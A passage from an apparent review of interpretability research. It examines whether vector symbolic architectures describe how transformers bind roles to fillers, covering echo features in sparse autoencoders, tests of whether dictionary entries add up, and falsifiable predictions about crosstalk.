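| A × dogs | (0, 0, 0, 1) | yes | no |

With 1,000 nouns instead of two, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would probably have 2,000 entries, two for each noun. The two entries for "cats" have a cosine of zero, so they look as unrelated as "cats" and "dogs". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The matrix A would show that the two entries belong together, but the dictionary doesn't contain it.

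Multiplying two concepts could produce many more entries. If any of 10,000 concepts can combine with any other, there are 100 million possible products. Many would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring" and "architecture", which might both be common enough to appear in a dictionary even if "inspiring architecture" is not.

Echo features could also make it harder to control a model. Suppose a layer adds A times the previous token's vector to each token's vector, and v is the direction for toxic content. A probe trained on a harmless final word might learn only Av, the trace left by a toxic previous word. Subtracting Av from every token would leave v in place wherever the current word is toxic. An effective edit might have to remove both, in different proportions. Wattenberg and Viégas present this mechanism as plausible, not observed,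 but they cite several reports that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best direction for changing it.

They also worried that binding IDs might be practically random in each text, which would keep dictionaries and probes from finding them. More encouragingly, later work on entity tracking found that the IDs mainly encode order.

### Tests of feature dictionaries

Wattenberg and Viégas proposed looking for a single matrix that pairs up many redundant features. As with role–filler formulas, the matrix must be tested on pairs that were not used to fit it, because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can map up to 4,096 linearly independent features to any targets.

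Zhang and McCoy built dictionaries from role–filler formulas, showing that seemingly separate features can have a common structure. They also trained ordinary sparse autoencoders, without labels, on the same template sentences. For each word–role pair, such as "actor" as subject, they measured how reliably a feature was more active when the pair was present than when it was absent. The averages were 94 to 98 percent for language models and 73 to 93 percent for embedding models.

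These scores don't show that the autoencoders learned separate features for each noun as subject and as object. A single feature for "actor" in either role would also score above 99 percent, because "actor" is the object in only about one in 77 of the sentences where it isn't the subject. Comparing only sentences that contain "actor" would settle the question. Lee and colleagues also leave open whether some entries in existing dictionaries are really bindings.

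Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether dictionary entries add up. If they do, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add entries for "yellow" and keep those for "shovel". Sparse autoencoders that were wide enough behaved this way on artificial sums of known features, but in real language models, adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the entries that were active at the noun.

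Bolik and colleagues say crosstalk alone is unlikely to explain such large losses. A specific entry could also be replacing a general one, but autoencoders designed to prevent this showed similar losses. The result counts against a simple sum, including the matrix scheme above, because a sum would leave the entries for "shovel" active. It would fit a multiplicative binding of "yellow" and "shovel", but also any other processing that depends on context.

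### The case for VSAs as models of transformers

The argument starts from the premise that transformers, like VSAs, store many features by adding nearly perpendicular vectors. The best objection is that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the VSA model leaves out the systematic overlaps that training creates. This omission limits the precision of the model's predictions, but the transformer's residual stream is still a sum of vectors.

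The comparison also depends on later layers reading the terms of this sum separately, as a VSA decoder does, which linear storage doesn't guarantee. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make features reinforce or suppress one another, so their joint effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects. This is a serious objection to using VSAs to explain a model's behaviour, but a less serious one to using them to describe what its vectors contain.

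Advocates also argue that a model must bind roles to fillers to understand "cats chase dogs". But transformers can use added tags and pointers between tokens instead. Wattenberg and Viégas doubted in 2024 that tensor-based binding mapped naturally onto current architectures, citing largely negative results for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The later success of role–filler formulas in language models weakens this objection for vectors that summarise a sentence, but the objection remains strong for looking up facts in a list.

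The comparison suggests that VSA theory can predict what transformers store and where they fail. A sceptic may object that the theory is too flexible, because a tensor product followed by a freely fitted matrix can imitate many different codes. The theory is useful only if it makes predictions that could be proved wrong.

### Predictions that could fail

One prediction is about how a word's vector changes with its role. Researchers could use some nouns to fit a matrix and an added constant that turn a noun's vector as a subject into its vector as an object, then test the fit on other nouns. They could also check whether the difference between the two vectors is the same for every noun.

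| How the model marks roles | Same change for every noun | One rule works for withheld nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Added tags | yes | yes |
| VSA binding | generally no | yes |
| Unrelated codes for each pair | no | no |

Experiments have already found interchangeable tags in lists of facts. They have also found a common rule in the vectors for template sentences, using withheld pairs as a test. The prediction for VSA binding would be wrong if this rule did not hold in ordinary text, or if a constant change were enough in every case.

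Another prediction is that crosstalk grows as √(M/N). Dhayalkar's proposed test, which adds artificial pairs to a model's hidden vectors, could check this. Doubling the number of active features should raise the noise by 41 percent, and doubling the width should lower it by 29 percent. Errors should rise much faster than the noise. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 candidates, the law predicts that about 1 percent of choices will be wrong with 88 active features and about 45 percent with 200.

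It would be useful to run this test on both random combinations of features and combinations common in text. If training has given nearly orthogonal directions to features that often occur together, common combinations should produce less crosstalk than the law predicts, and the law would describe unusual inputs better than ordinary ones.

The same law could help distinguish summaries from pointers. If a model has to answer from one summary vector, adding more facts of equal strength should make every fact harder to read. If it looks up facts in separate tokens, extra facts should cause errors only when their addresses are easy to confuse.
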